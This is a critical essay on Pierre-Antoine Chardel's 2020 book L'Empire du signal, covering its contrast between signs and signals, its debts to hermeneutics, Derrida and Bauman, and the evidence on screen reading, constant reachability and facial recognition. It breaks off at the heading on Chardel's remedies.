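# Pierre-Antoine Chardel's L'Empire du signal: writing, screens and the loss of interpretation

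## The book, its author and the ideas it draws on

*L'Empire du signal. De l'écrit aux écrans* ("The Empire of the Signal: From Writing to Screens") is a 286-page essay by the French philosopher and sociologist Pierre-Antoine Chardel, published in 2020 by CNRS Éditions, the publishing house of France's national research centre. Chardel argues that automated signals are taking over work that readers used to do by interpreting signs, and that the culture of writing offers a remedy. A sign in this sense stands for something else, and a reader has to work out its meaning in context, whereas a signal triggers a set response in a person or a machine without needing interpretation.

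According to the book's summary, warnings about screen addiction have become a ritual and do little to help people notice how screens are changing their lives. Chardel asks his readers to stop thinking as users and turn to theories of writing to understand digital change. He thinks a society of screens badly needs tools of interpretation, which written culture developed long ago. Reading trains what the summary calls an "intelligence of contexts". Chardel claims that our condition as beings who interpret and the future of democratic societies are at stake.

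The reviewer for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, a French political journal, finds that Chardel is criticising the passivity screens can produce in their users, and that in every chapter he asks whether what is technologically possible is always humanly and socially desirable. Chardel does not want people to give up their devices. The title recalls Roland Barthes's *L'Empire des signes* (1970), an essay on Japan as a world of signs. Near the end of the review, the reviewer also plays on "signal" and "sign", hoping that people will learn to live under the empire of the sign instead.

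The book is not free to read. Torrossa, an online shop for academic publishers, sells the PDF for €17.99 before tax, and the printed copy cost €25 on publication. Anyone without a copy can check the thesis against the summary and many of Chardel's own sentences against the review, which quotes him at length. The quotations seldom include his reasons, and where he gives reasons in interviews, he is addressing other audiences outside the book. The reviewer discusses the pressure of time, then writing and historical memory, digital technology at work, the kind of social theory that an age of mass data requires, and finally surveillance and art. This order may not match the book's chapters.

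### A philosopher among engineers

Chardel was born in 1971 and trained in both philosophy and social science. His *CV in English* lists a master's degree in philosophy from Nanterre (1995), another in history and civilisations (1996), and a doctorate in philosophy and social sciences (2000) from both the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school, and Laval University in Quebec. In 2012 he gained the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. The national council that vets university professors has approved him in philosophy, sociology and the history of science and technology, according to his profile at Sciences Po médialab.

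Chardel teaches social science and ethics at Télécom SudParis, an engineering school, and at the business school of the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of French engineering and management schools. Many of his students will go on to build or run the systems he writes about. In Ouishare's *Understanding our digital environment is the very condition of our freedom*, an interview from after the book's publication, he says that most students do not react when he talks about biometrics, but become uneasy when they see a photograph of someone's face being measured, with its dimensions and shape worked out. With the designer Olaf Avenati, he also ran a joint course between his own schools and the art and design school in Reims, where students designed a tool to show in real time which companies were exploiting their data. He does not think a picture is enough by itself, and says that, as with a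 text, what counts is the work the viewer does on it.

Chardel calls his research "socio-philosophy", and since 2017 he has run an EHESS seminar on it with the philosopher Valérie Charolles. In their programme for *Seminar Socio-philosophy of the present time* (2021), the two ask philosophers to stay close to human affairs and resist building systems. The seminar is hosted by the VP-IP Chair, a research chair on personal information that Chardel co-founded in 2013. He illustrates the method in *Sociology and philosophy combine to offer a better understanding of the digital*, an interview for his institute's magazine, I'MTech. Artificial intelligence raises different issues in a chatbot than in a robot that assists people at home. Privacy means something different in the former East Germany, with its memory of a totalitarian state, than in North America. A Japanese user with a Buddhist or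 Shinto background may not find it strange for an object to have a soul. These examples help explain the summary's phrase about an intelligence of contexts. The book's own vocabulary does not easily meet this standard, since "screens" covers an e-reader, a payroll system and a video feed, which people use in very different ways.

Before *L'Empire du signal*, Chardel had written separately on most of its subjects. He published a book on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman in 2013 and one on security policy and digital surveillance in 2014. In 2016 he and Avenati edited *Datalogie*, a collection on the forms that digital data take. *Digital Identities in Tension* (2019), which he wrote with Armen Khatchatourov and others, deals with autonomy and control online. The French daily Libération reports a distinction of his that comes close to the new book's subject. He would separate "screen writings",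 the messages that fill working life, from the "writing on screen" he values, an act of creation that computers and connected interfaces have redefined.

### The title phrase in 2019

In 2019, a year before the book, Chardel used its title for a narrower text, "L'empire du signal, ou les dangers d'un contrôle social par les corps" (the empire of the signal, or the dangers of social control through bodies), according to the publication list kept by TIB, a German science library. It came out during a French argument over facial recognition. Nice had tried the technology on consenting visitors at its carnival that February, and the data protection authority had been calling for a democratic debate on new uses of cameras since the previous autumn.

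Colonel Dominique Schoenher cites the article in *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôles préventifs sur la voie publique, l'enjeu de l'acceptabilité*, a September 2019 note for CREOGN, the research centre of the French gendarmerie's officer school. He uses it, along with a piece by Asma Mhalla of Sciences Po, to support the view that people who unlock phones and pay with their faces grow less sensitive to facial recognition. Schoenher broadly favours police trials of the technology under legal and scientific control. Yet the appeal he describes is that it automates identification, tracking and searching and makes the check invisible, which is close to what worries Chardel.

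In the Ouishare interview, Chardel says that our data and our bodies "speak for us" because they send signals simply by being present, and a recognition system picks these up at a distance. For example, a camera at a station gate captures a face, software compares it with a stored template, and the gate opens or an alert goes out. The traveller has said nothing, and no one has had to wonder who they are or what they are doing there. Chardel calls this infantilising in the literal sense, since the Latin *infans* means one who does not speak. The book extends the phrase from faces to words and images. This is a much bigger claim, because a face at a gate is clearly a signal, while a message or news photograph on a phone still reaches a person who may or may not stop to interpret it.

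### Hermeneutics: understanding and explanation

The reviewer lists the thinkers who most influenced the essay: Jacques Derrida, Emmanuel Levinas, Edgar Morin, Bernard Stiegler, Andrew Feenberg and, above all, Bauman. Their work has an older tradition behind it, hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation. Hermeneutics began as a set of rules for reading difficult texts, mainly scripture, law and the classics. In the nineteenth century the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey extended it to human life in general, using a distinction between explanation and understanding that still organises the field. We explain a natural event by deriving it from causes or laws, whereas we understand an action or a work by grasping what it means to the people involved. A physiologist can explain why a man's arm went up at an auction, but seeing that he was bidding takes knowledge of auctions, and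 perhaps of the man.

Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) denied that a reader could interpret a text without a starting point. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he described understanding as a circle. A reader comes to a text with expectations, projects a meaning onto the whole, finds that some part does not fit, and revises. The reader needs these expectations to begin understanding the text, so they cannot be removed first. Through revision, the reader's horizon and the text's come to overlap, and since each generation starts from a different place, no reading is final. Chardel draws on Gadamer's essay on the path towards writing for the idea that those who can think for themselves truly profit from what is written. The idea goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates worries that writing will give people the appearance of wisdom without the substance, a worry that Gadamer and Chardel both answer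 by looking to the reader.

The reviewer's list omits Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005), though his vocabulary appears throughout the quoted passages. Ricoeur held that a written text becomes independent of its author's intentions, its first audience and the situation in which it arose. This distance gives the reader a task, and reading is complete only when readers make their own what was foreign to them, which Ricoeur called appropriation. Chardel similarly writes that interpretation happens "thanks to the distance" between an author and a receiver, and that it defines human beings as creatures of culture. He also prefers a "work of memory" to a "duty of memory", arguing that the duty can bypass the critical work of historians, a warning Ricoeur gave in *Memory, History, Forgetting* (2000).

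Chardel and Ricoeur seem to disagree about explanation. For Ricoeur, analysing the structure of a story was a stage on the way to understanding it, and explaining more meant understanding better. Chardel says that understanding the human world "is not an explanation" and that this world is therefore irreducible to any attempt at modelling. Taken strictly, this is closer to Dilthey than to Ricoeur, and it would rule out too much. A statistical model of how rumours spread does not show what a rumour means to those who pass it on, but it may help an interpreter decide where to look. The reviewer also reports that Chardel warns against schemes of explanation that give up the search for understanding, which leaves room for those that serve it. This milder reading is probably fairer, given the importance he attaches to field studies in the I'MTech interview.

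### Derrida: writing as presence and absence

Jacques Derrida (1930–2004) also starts from Plato's complaint about writing. A speaker is there to explain what they meant, while a reader can only go back to the same words. Philosophers had generally concluded that writing is only a substitute for speech. In *Of Grammatology* (1967) and the lecture "Signature Event Context" (1971), Derrida argued that this supposed defect of writing is a condition of all signs. A shopping list has to be legible when the person who wrote it has left the house, and it would stay legible if that person died. Spoken words must also be repeatable without the person who first used them, and in settings that person never foresaw. A word that could work only once, for one speaker and one occasion, would not be a word. Because signs must be repeatable in this way, something of their meaning is always missing from any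 given use.

For Chardel, a text is a "play of presence and absence" that keeps its readers in tension and always leaves them with more questions. The reviewer quotes the phrase without attributing it to anyone, but Derrida used nearly the same words in a 1966 lecture, and it seems clear that Chardel is drawing on him.

It is less clear how much the debt to Derrida helps Chardel. If every sign works in the absence of its source, then so do text messages, captions and lines of code, and Derrida's argument gives no ground for thinking that paper invites interpretation while a screen shuts it down. The difference must come from something else, such as the speed at which messages arrive or how much a machine has sorted them before anyone looks. Gadamer and Derrida also disagree with each other. When they met in Paris in 1981, Gadamer held that anyone who tries to understand another person must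 begin with good will towards them, and Derrida doubted that interpretation depends on good will. Chardel can draw on both because he needs only the view they share, that a text leaves its reader with work to do.

### Bauman: from producers to consumers

Chardel's discussion of speed draws mainly on Zygmunt Bauman (1925–2017), the Polish-born sociologist who taught at Leeds. In *Liquid Modernity* (2000), Bauman divided the modern age into a solid phase and a liquid one. The solid phase was the age of the large factory, where owners and workers depended on one another and expected to go on doing so. Society valued people chiefly as producers, and they had good reason to save, wait and plan. In the liquid phase, capital moves easily, jobs and partnerships are provisional, and society treats people mainly as consumers. A consumer economy depends on people tiring of what they have. Long commitments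 become a handicap, and the habit of waiting is no longer much use.

Chardel borrows the contrast to describe what he calls hypermodernity, the present age of speed and constant connection. He writes that people want to live everything at once and that no critical perspective challenges "the primacy of what is new". The reviewer connects this to the book's main opposition between signal and sign. The code and the signal come from short time, while the sign needs the long time of reflection.

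Bauman also matters to the book for his work on interpretation. He wrote a study of hermeneutics and social science in 1978, and in *Legislators and Interpreters* (1987) he argued that intellectuals had lost their authority to lay down rules for society and had become translators between communities. Chardel has written at length about this side of Bauman, describing him as a sociologist who deciphers the most ambivalent parts of contemporary experience and looks for gaps where meaning can still emerge. This more hopeful side of Bauman probably explains why the essay, despite its gloomy title, ends with art and invention.

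Bauman's *Liquid Modernity* came out seven years before the first iPhone, and the main causes it gives are economic: mobile capital, weaker institutions and the pull of consumption. If Bauman was right about those, people would have less time for slow reading even without screens.

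## Signs, signals and the argument that interpretation is being displaced

If a consumer economy would leave people little time for slow reading anyway, Chardel has to explain what screens add. His answer depends on the difference between a sign and a signal. The reviewer for Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes no definition of either word from the book, so it helps to borrow one from the linguist Émile Benveniste (1902–1976), who taught comparative grammar at the Collège de France and drew much the same contrast with more care. The reviewer does not list Benveniste as an influence, and Chardel may not have had him in mind.

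### What makes something a signal

In *Problèmes de linguistique générale* (1966), Benveniste defines a signal as a physical fact with a natural or conventional tie to another physical fact. Lightning announces a storm, and a bell announces a meal. People can learn such ties, and so can animals, as Pavlov's dogs did. A symbol, which has the role Chardel gives to the sign, has no natural tie to what it stands for, and whoever receives it has to interpret it. Benveniste thinks a trained animal obeys a word because it has learned to recognise the word as a signal, and that it will never interpret the word as a symbol, as its owner can.

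A signal can carry detailed information. In *Animal Communication and Human Language*, Benveniste discusses Karl von Frisch's discovery that a honeybee returning from a distant source of food dances in the hive to show the other bees where the food is. The axis of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun, and the tempo gives the distance, from nine or ten cycles in fifteen seconds for food a hundred metres away to two for food six kilometres away. Benveniste still calls this a signal code, because the dance is always about food, it does not break up into parts that a bee could recombine, and other bees never reply with a dance of their own. By this standard, a navigation app's instructions are also signals, however precise they are.

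In *Grammaire comparée*, a summary of his lectures, Benveniste (1968) says that a linguistic sign only has to be recognisable as meaningful, while messages belong to utterances, which refer to a particular situation. In these terms, Chardel wants to protect the utterance more than the sign. Anyone who knows the language recognises the word "fine", but working out why a friend sent it tonight requires knowing the friend.

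Whether something works as a signal or a sign depends a great deal on the person receiving it. Drivers usually brake at a red light without considering the intention behind it, and this makes everyone safer. But a driver who has waited five minutes at a red light on an empty road starts interpreting it, asking whether it is broken. Similarly, a phone notification usually prompts an automatic response, but for someone with a relative in intensive care, a buzz at four in the morning is a sign before they have looked at the screen.

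The friend's "fine" could be a signal or a sign. If the question was whether seven o'clock suits, it is a signal that settles the matter. After an argument, it is a sign that needs interpreting, since it might mean forgiveness or the opposite. Even a poem can be used as a signal. In June 1944 the BBC broadcast lines from Paul Verlaine's "Chanson d'automne" to tell a French Resistance network to start sabotaging railways. Its members had to recognise the lines but did not need to consider what Verlaine meant by them.

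Whether something is a signal depends on what a person or system does with it, so counting screens can't measure what Chardel calls the empire of the signal. The phrase also covers two different situations. A person may react at once to a message that deserved some thought, but can still reread it. A spam filter may delete an email before anyone has the chance to interpret it. Better reading habits can help only in the first situation.

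### The argument step by step

Neither Chardel nor the reviewer sets the argument out in steps, but the quotations and the book's summary suggest roughly this:

1. A written text leaves things unsaid, and the distance between author and reader obliges the reader to interpret.
2. Interpreting trains judgement.
3. Screens and automated processing favour what is immediate and coded, and people hand reading and writing over to machines.
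4. Data cannot replace understanding.
5. So a society that runs on signals loses its capacity to interpret, unless it makes an effort to keep it.

Other writers have independently reached similar conclusions. The essayist Jean-Pierre Vidal asks what people can be communicating when they communicate all the time, and complains of a "cholera" in which the sign has become a mere signal. Chardel likewise holds that too much communicability leads to a failure to communicate.

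### What a text leaves unsaid

Chardel thinks that writing always leaves something out, so its readers have to keep interpreting it. An image, by contrast, can make people believe what it shows. But phone messages often leave out more than books do. Benoît (2022), in the Libération article that quotes Chardel, points out that they arrive without gestures, and that the recipient often does not know where the sender is or what mood they are in. The linguist Béatrice Fracchiolla tells Benoît that people have to answer ever faster and let their emotions guide them, which leads to misunderstandings. On this account, phone users have plenty to interpret but too little time to do it, so Chardel's argument seems to work better as a criticism of haste than of screens.

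Chardel also uses the idea of distance in two ways. For him, the distance between an author and a reader makes interpretation possible, but screens act as a symbolic firewall, reassuring us by putting a distance between us and others. A novel also keeps its reader at a safe distance from the murderer it describes, so he needs to explain why distance leads a reader to interpret but lets someone at a screen avoid doing so. The best explanation is probably the one he gives Ouishare, borrowing from Sartre, that every text is incomplete until a reader takes it up. He applies this to images and information as well, which makes the reader's effort more important than the distance.

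### The work of memory

Historical writing is Chardel's main example of interpretation that never ends. Since the 1990s French politicians and teachers have often spoken of a *devoir de mémoire*, a duty of memory, especially towards the Jews whom the Vichy regime helped to deport. Chardel prefers a *travail de mémoire*, a work of memory, because he wants an account of an event to be faithful to its "otherness". The duty is to remember a past event, whereas the work involves asking who left the records, what they leave out and why historians disagree about them.

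A French dispute that he is not quoted as discussing shows how the duty can crowd out the work. In 2005 parliament passed a law requiring school programmes to recognise the "positive role" of the French presence overseas. Historians protested, and the government withdrew the clause the following year. The law had decided what schools should conclude before any historical inquiry. A commemoration can similarly become something close to a signal if people lay a wreath and observe a silence on the set date without asking anything about the event.

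Chardel adds that historical writing teaches people to distance themselves from what they think they know, at a time when screens seem to give them everything. But statutes, plaques and school textbooks are also written, and they can fix people's responses as effectively as phones can. The example is good evidence that societies need interpretation, but weaker evidence that writing protects it.

Romele (2016), in *Herméneutique du digital*, finds a related weakness in Ricœur, whose vocabulary of memory Chardel shares. Ricœur describes the archive as the point where spoken testimony is written down and the historian becomes a reader. Romele replies that written documents do not capture all of the past. He mentions *cante alentejano*, a Portuguese singing tradition that UNESCO recognised as intangible heritage in 2014 and that archivists can hardly preserve without recordings. Recordings need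 critical study as much as documents do, so some of the work of memory has to happen in front of a screen.

### Plato made the same complaint about writing

Plato's *Phaedrus* raises a difficulty for the claim that interpreting trains judgement. Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory. Thamus answered that it would weaken memory, because people would rely on outside marks instead of remembering for themselves. Socrates adds that written words, like paintings, cannot answer questions. Chardel makes a similar complaint about screens, but he prescribes writing, which is what Plato was criticising. If Plato's worry was excessive, Chardel's may be too.

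Thamus was partly right, however, since few people in literate societies can recite an epic. They gained a great deal from writing, but only because generations of teachers and commentators worked out how to read well. Chardel tells Ouishare that literary criticism long ago developed tools for analysing texts, which pupils learn from secondary school onwards, but that schools have not done enough to apply them to digital media. On this reading, the *Phaedrus* is a precedent for his remedy. The two cases differ, though, because a scroll stored what its reader might forget and he still had to do the reading himself, whereas software that ranks posts has made part of the selection before the reader arrives.

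Chardel also takes from Gadamer the claim that the people who truly profit from writing are those who can think for themselves, which is more of a problem for his argument. It makes judgement a condition of good reading, while the argument depends on judgement being a result. Both could be true, just as training makes people fit and fit people get more out of training. But then the people who most need help, those who can't yet think for themselves, would get the least from written culture. We would have to study actual readers, rather than rely on Plato or Gadamer, to learn whether written culture trains judgement better than conversation or a good film does.

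### Do screens break with writing?

Chardel writes that people have delegated to machines the knowledge of how to read and write, and that machine criteria tend to crush the meaning of words. He wants philosophers to study "tele-communicational action", his term for interaction at a distance through devices, as well as communication in general. The reviewer gives no example of the delegation, but Benoît's article does. People now write for machines that process their words before any human reads them. Someone who adds a hashtag to a post does an archivist's job for the platform. The hashtag is a signal to the sorting software, but it may also be a joke that followers have to interpret.

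The book's subtitle, "from writing to screens", suggests that screens have replaced writing. Valérie Charolles, who runs the EHESS seminar with Chardel, tells Benoît that people predicted this when computer screens appeared, but that the reverse happened. Benoît reports that people in France send 1.4 billion emails and 380 million text messages a day. Yves Jeanneret, who studies communication, says that much of the talk about a "civilisation of the screen" shows great indifference to screens and to the signs people can see on them.

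Mauro Carbone and Graziano Lingua, in a book on the anthropology of screens, find more continuity than rupture. Jenny (2026) explains in his review, *De la peau à l'écran*, that the word "screen" goes back to a Frankish root for a shield, which protected its bearer and often displayed an emblem. From the sixteenth century the French *écran* meant a fire screen, usually a decorated one. So screens have long hidden things as well as shown them. Writing has always needed a surface too, and on today's screens people read as much as they look. Carbone and Lingua do not appear to be answering Chardel, but they support his argument on one point when they describe an "ideology of transparency", in which what a screen shows makes people forget the algorithms that shape it.

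Derrida's early work makes it hard to oppose writing to technique. Romele recalls Derrida's introduction to Husserl's *Origin of Geometry*, which deals with how a theorem outlives its discoverer. Without language, the theorem would stay in one person's head. Once someone has written it down, others can take it up, but it then depends on ink and paper, and a fire could destroy every copy. Writing was thus a technique for storing and repeating marks long before computers, and a copyist could reproduce a proof without understanding it.

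Chardel could accept all of this and still draw a narrower contrast. A copyist who does not follow a proof still leaves it for someone who will. A credit-scoring program takes an applicant's records and returns a refusal, and perhaps no one ever reads them. Both are techniques, but only the program reaches a decision without leaving the interpretation to a later reader. Chardel would have to give up the simple opposition between the page and the screen, but he would have a better description of what worries him.

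### What data leave out

Chardel tells Ouishare that data are always incomplete and constructed by people, which is true but does not show that better data could never replace understanding. Bachimont (2021) gives fuller reasons in *La complexité herméneutique à l'épreuve du calcul*. He describes what a computer handles as *calculi*, the Latin for pebbles. A pebble used for counting can stand for anything because it means nothing by itself. The smallest units a computer can handle in a text are characters, whereas a reader works with the parts that matter and can pick them out only by already interpreting the whole. Software can find the four letters in the friend's "fine", but none of them contains the resentment. Bachimont thinks a larger database would not solve this problem, because the context that guides a reader lies outside the database.

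His other reason is that people interpret the systems they belong to and change their behaviour as a result. If residents learn that a model has marked their street as dangerous, they may move away or start a neighbourhood watch, and the model's description of the street will then be out of date.

*Qu'est-ce que veut dire interpréter dans le cadre d'une herméneutique (du) numérique ?* (De Angelis, 2021) draws a similar distinction between machines, which tend to convert one code into another regardless of context, and human interpretation, which depends on context. The machines follow instructions of the form "if x appears, do y", which is almost a definition of a signal. Both accounts are weak in that they describe a computer at its lowest level. Single neurons do not understand anything either, and language models can now often use context to resolve an ambiguous sentence. The lack of understanding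 in a computer's basic operations is therefore weaker evidence against machine interpretation than it seemed in 2021.

Romele argues the opposite. In a 2017 text that De Angelis quotes, he calls digital technologies "hermeneutic by nature", because they represent and therefore interpret the world, and their users bring the result back into their own lives. De Angelis gives the example of an online tax return, where taxpayers have to make sense of the form and filling it in has consequences for their own lives. According to *L'interface entre philosophie et numérique* (2021), an essay in the journal Implications philosophiques, a computer's empty signs acquire meaning only through the interface. Cléo Collomb, summarising work by Jeanneret and Emmanuël Souchier, describes even clicking on a hyperlink as a full act of reading and writing, although the browser processes the click as an instruction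 to load an address.

If interfaces are full of signs, Chardel's "empire of the signal" is an exaggeration. His practical advice still holds up quite well, because someone chose the headings on the tax form and most taxpayers never think about that choice. Romele's 2016 article usefully divides criticism of this kind in two. Some critics approach digital technology from outside and point to experiences it cannot capture, which he finds valuable but likely to cut the humanities off from digital research. Others work from inside. He cites Noortje Marres and Carolin Gerlitz, who compared online tools for mapping topics with a method sociologists had used since the 1980s. The results looked alike, but the online tools favoured whatever was current, while the older method picked out new subjects as they emerged.

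Chardel criticises from outside when he writes that no model can capture the human world. Marres and Gerlitz's comparison supports his complaint about the primacy of the new better than this general claim does, because it shows where the preference for the new enters a particular tool. Romele was writing four years before *L'Empire du signal*, so he was not replying to it. He and Chardel do move in the same circles, and the programme of MICA's colloquium *Hyper Interpretation* (2024) lists them as consecutive speakers.

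### Two ways of writing on a screen

Chardel concludes that a society of signals loses its capacity to interpret. This is true only if people are interpreting less overall, and it is not obvious that they are, because people often interpret signals as signs. When a messaging app automatically marks a text as read, for example, a sender who has waited two hours for a reply may spend the evening working out what the silence means.

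Chardel's distinction in Libération between *écrits d'écran*, the messages of working life, and *écriture à l'écran*, creative writing on screen, suggests a more modest thesis. The term *écrit d'écran* goes back to Souchier, who used it in the 1990s for text on computer screens generally, without disapproval. Chardel objects to what he calls, as quoted by Benoît, a habit of valuing interactions over exchanges through signs. In such interactions, each message exists mainly to prompt the next. Someone writing a novel on a laptop uses the same screen differently, and Chardel asks for more of this when he calls for creative interactions with our screens.

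The distinction is still rough. It seems to sort writing into work and creation by occasion, although a manager may spend an hour getting a difficult email right and a novelist may fill pages by formula. If the manager's email counts as writing in Chardel's sense, the manager mostly needed an hour in which nobody expected an answer. Serge Bouchardon, who studies digital writing at Compiègne, tells Benoît that even creative writing on a screen never starts from a blank sheet, since software and platforms impose their own codes. Nietzsche noticed something similar when his eyesight was failing and he tried an early typewriter, which changed the rhythm of his sentences.

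## Attention, selfhood and critical thought under constant connection

Chardel uses the term *joignabilité permanente*, or permanent reachability, for what takes away an hour like the manager's. According to the reviewer for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he argues in the book that people who can always be reached lose the breaks in which they dream, think and write. He thinks this also harms how people become themselves and how well they judge what they see. He explains why more fully in the Ouishare interview and in an article with the philosopher Bernard Reber.

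### Always reachable

In *Os riscos do agir telecomunicacional* ("The risks of tele-communicational action"; an earlier version appeared in French in 2011), Chardel and Reber (2021) cite research on people waiting for a reply. Some behaved compulsively, even though they admitted that the message didn't matter much. If that is typical, expecting a message is enough to ruin a break even if the phone never rings, because someone who may have to answer at any moment will not start anything that takes an hour.

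According to the reviewer, Chardel criticises organisations that get their staff to communicate constantly in the belief that this makes everything transparent and helps the work along. He argues that the speed instead drives out courtesy and any effort at style, and that people stop listening to one another.

The article with Reber explains how this might happen. Its title adapts "communicative action", the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for people coordinating what they do by reaching an understanding rather than by threats or bargaining. Chardel and Reber object that Habermas ignores the devices through which people communicate. Two people talking in a room keep checking that the other is following. The linguist Roman Jakobson called this the phatic function of language, and "Can you hear me?" is a typical example. Someone sending an email can't check, and doesn't know whether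 a colleague will read it at a desk or while running for a train. People then misunderstand each other and are more aggressive than they would be face to face, and some of their next messages are needed to repair the damage.

In their footnotes, Chardel and Reber concede that the phatic function survives online in an altered form, and that writing has always separated senders from readers. They say the change is in the timing. This seems right, since letter writers did not know where their readers would be either, but they did not expect an answer within hours. Lost context and lost breaks are also separate problems, since a video call lets people see each other's faces and ask "Can you hear me?", but a day of back-to-back calls leaves no time to think.

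### What reading experiments can show

There is little direct evidence on whether permanent reachability makes people worse at interpreting. The closest large body of research compares reading on paper with reading on screens. *Decoding digital reading* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2026) pooled 56 studies of reading comprehension on paper, computers, tablets, e-readers and smartphones. It used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect comparisons to direct ones. For example, an experiment comparing paper with tablets and another comparing tablets with phones together give an estimate of the difference between paper and phones.

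Readers did best overall on paper and worst on smartphones, but the gap depended heavily on scrolling. When people had to scroll, paper had an advantage of 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the device, which means the average paper reader would do better than roughly two thirds of screen readers. When nobody had to scroll, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the difference was not reliable.

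So the screen itself does not seem to be the main problem. This is a difficulty for a book subtitled "from writing to screens", although Chardel worries most about news feeds and message threads, which people do scroll through. Scrolling may not be the whole explanation, because texts that need scrolling are probably longer on average and the studies may differ in other ways.

These experiments measure comprehension, which is only part of interpretation. Clinton's earlier meta-analysis, *Reading from paper compared to screens* (2019), is closer to Chardel's subject because it separated literal questions from inferential ones, which require readers to work out something the text does not state. The disadvantage of screens was similar for both, whereas we might expect a larger gap on inferential questions if screens did particular harm to interpretation. There was also no difference between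 paper and screens for stories, though a story usually leaves more for its reader to interpret than a textbook chapter.

But an inferential question on a test has a correct answer, whereas people can reasonably disagree for years about why Hamlet delays. Clinton also found that people reading on paper judged more accurately how well they had done. This finding supports Chardel more, because a reader who wrongly thinks they have understood a passage has no reason to go back to it.

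Paper-and-screen comparisons also don't test what happens when messages keep arriving. Research on interruptions is more relevant, but its findings are mixed. According to *Distractions in digital reading*, a 2025 meta-analysis, some earlier studies found that distractions harmed comprehension, while others found that they helped it or made no significant difference.

Chardel's claim is also about habits that form over years, as is the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's distinction between deep attention, which stays on one object for a long time, and hyper-attention, which spreads over several and needs constant stimulation. Alombert's (2023) essay on what has gone wrong with digital media, *De l’« ère post-média » à l’« ère post-vérité », et au-delà*, uses this distinction to describe the move from print to digital media. Testing a claim about such habits would mean following people for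 months or years, because a comprehension test after one reading can't settle it. Researchers would ask participants to interpret difficult texts at the beginning and end, and perhaps have some of them switch off their notifications in between.

### The informational jar

Chardel worries that life online hinders what he calls subjectivation, the process by which someone becomes a distinct person. He tells Ouishare that this happens through meeting what is different from oneself. He compares people online to fish in a bowl, who keep seeing their own tastes and data reflected back at them. In this "informational jar", he says, they are comfortable but find it hard to become anyone else.

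For example, when someone plays three sad songs after a break-up, a music app recommends more, and playing those confirms the app's prediction. A friend might have played them something they hated. Alombert makes the same point about dating apps, where people look for someone who meets criteria they have already set, although meeting someone can change what a person wants.

Chardel accepts the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron's view that people need others' approval to develop, and objects only when the search for it becomes a compulsion. He doesn't say when that happens, and it probably differs from person to person. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may find people like themselves online for the first time. An algorithm that recommends more of the same would then help them develop a sense of self, at least for a while.

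The screen adds a second difficulty because it both exposes and protects people. Users of social networks show more and more of their lives, including the intimate parts, yet they can look at other people from the sofa without risking much. Chardel takes the idea of protection from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who argued in 1956 that radio and television brought the world within reach while keeping it at a safe distance. He contrasts this with the view of Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher of ethics, that the other person always disturbs us. Chardel thinks that encounters are worth having because of this disturbance, and that it disappears when people communicate through networks.

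Chardel and Reber use Levinas to explain why people find it easier to be unyielding in an email than in person. Levinas thought ethics begins with the other person's face, and someone writing an email does not see the recipient flinch. They also recall Plato's story of Gyges, whose ring made him invisible, and ask whether people feel equally responsible for what they say at a distance.

Chardel and Reber read Levinas as tying the ethical relation to living speech. This is a difficulty for *L'Empire du signal*, because a book has no face either, which would make a novel no better than an email. Chardel can answer that a good book disturbs its reader in a different way, by presenting a life or an argument that the reader would never have chosen. That would help someone get out of the jar. But a book can't object to what the reader has just said, as a person across the table can, so reading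 can be only part of his remedy.

### Facial recognition and being without speech

TIB's list of Chardel's publications includes a 2016 article, "Quand la communication perd la parole" ("When communication loses speech"). Facial recognition is his clearest example of what losing speech might mean.

A facial recognition system measures how similar a face is to a stored template, and the operator decides how similar the two must be to count as a match. A report by the French Sénat therefore calls the technology probabilistic, and distinguishes two uses. In authentication, the system checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a traveller puts a passport on a reader at the border. In identification, it searches for a match among many stored faces, and the person need not have claimed any identity.

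Chardel's description fits identification much better. As the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2022) points out, facial recognition can work without any interaction and without people knowing that an algorithm is analysing their faces.

This is why Chardel calls the process infantilising. When parents take a baby to the doctor, the whole conversation is about the baby, but the parents do the talking. An adult whom a camera identifies in the street is in a similar position, because the system identifies them before anyone has asked who they are. They lose the chance to give their own name, explain what they are doing there, refuse to answer, or ask why the other person wants to know.

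The CREOGN note that cites Chardel suggests, though, that automatic checks might end years of argument over police stopping people because of how they look, if the algorithms were free of bias. A young man whom the police have stopped four times this month may not feel that they respected his capacity for speech by questioning him, and he might well prefer to be checked by a camera.

Chardel's strongest reply would be that the young man can at least dispute a stop he knows about. If a system wrongly matches him with a suspect and the police come to his door, he must argue against a result he never saw. So the charge of infantilisation is most convincing where people cannot dispute the result, and much weaker for someone unlocking their own phone.

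### Data, news and the long term

A match on a screen is also an example of what Chardel calls taking the data for the real. He tells Ouishare that data give immediate access to things, which is comfortable and makes it easy to forget how much they leave out. A manager who sees a chart of how quickly employees answer messages might conclude that the slowest is the least committed, when that employee may be the only one who reads to the end before replying. Having the chart makes the manager less likely to ask why the employee is slow.

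Chardel's remedy is a kind of freedom he associates with Spinoza, who thought people believe they are free because they know what they want but not what makes them want it. People become freer by understanding those causes, which for Chardel would now include the systems and data flows that influence us. Someone who wants to know why a video appeared on their phone, for example, needs a causal explanation of how the app ranks videos. The interview therefore supports the milder reading of Chardel's remarks against explanation.

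The news harms critical thought in a different way. Chardel borrows the phrase "emotional communism" from Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed, who used it to describe how live media make huge numbers of people feel the same thing at the same moment. Chardel argues that people under a constant flow of information can't imagine other futures. They have to react to each alert immediately, and the next one arrives before they can ask what should happen in twenty years.

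Alombert offers a possible explanation of how people can be alone with their own reflections and also share everyone else's emotions. On her account, platforms make individuals compete for likes and followers, and most of them lose. Their isolation then leads them to seek recognition by joining a crowd behind some person or idea, often against a common enemy.

Some crowds of this kind look beyond the present. The school strikes for the climate, which spread partly through social media in 2018 and 2019, were about the second half of the century. Constant news may make long-term thinking harder, but it evidently doesn't prevent it.

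### Chardel's remedies

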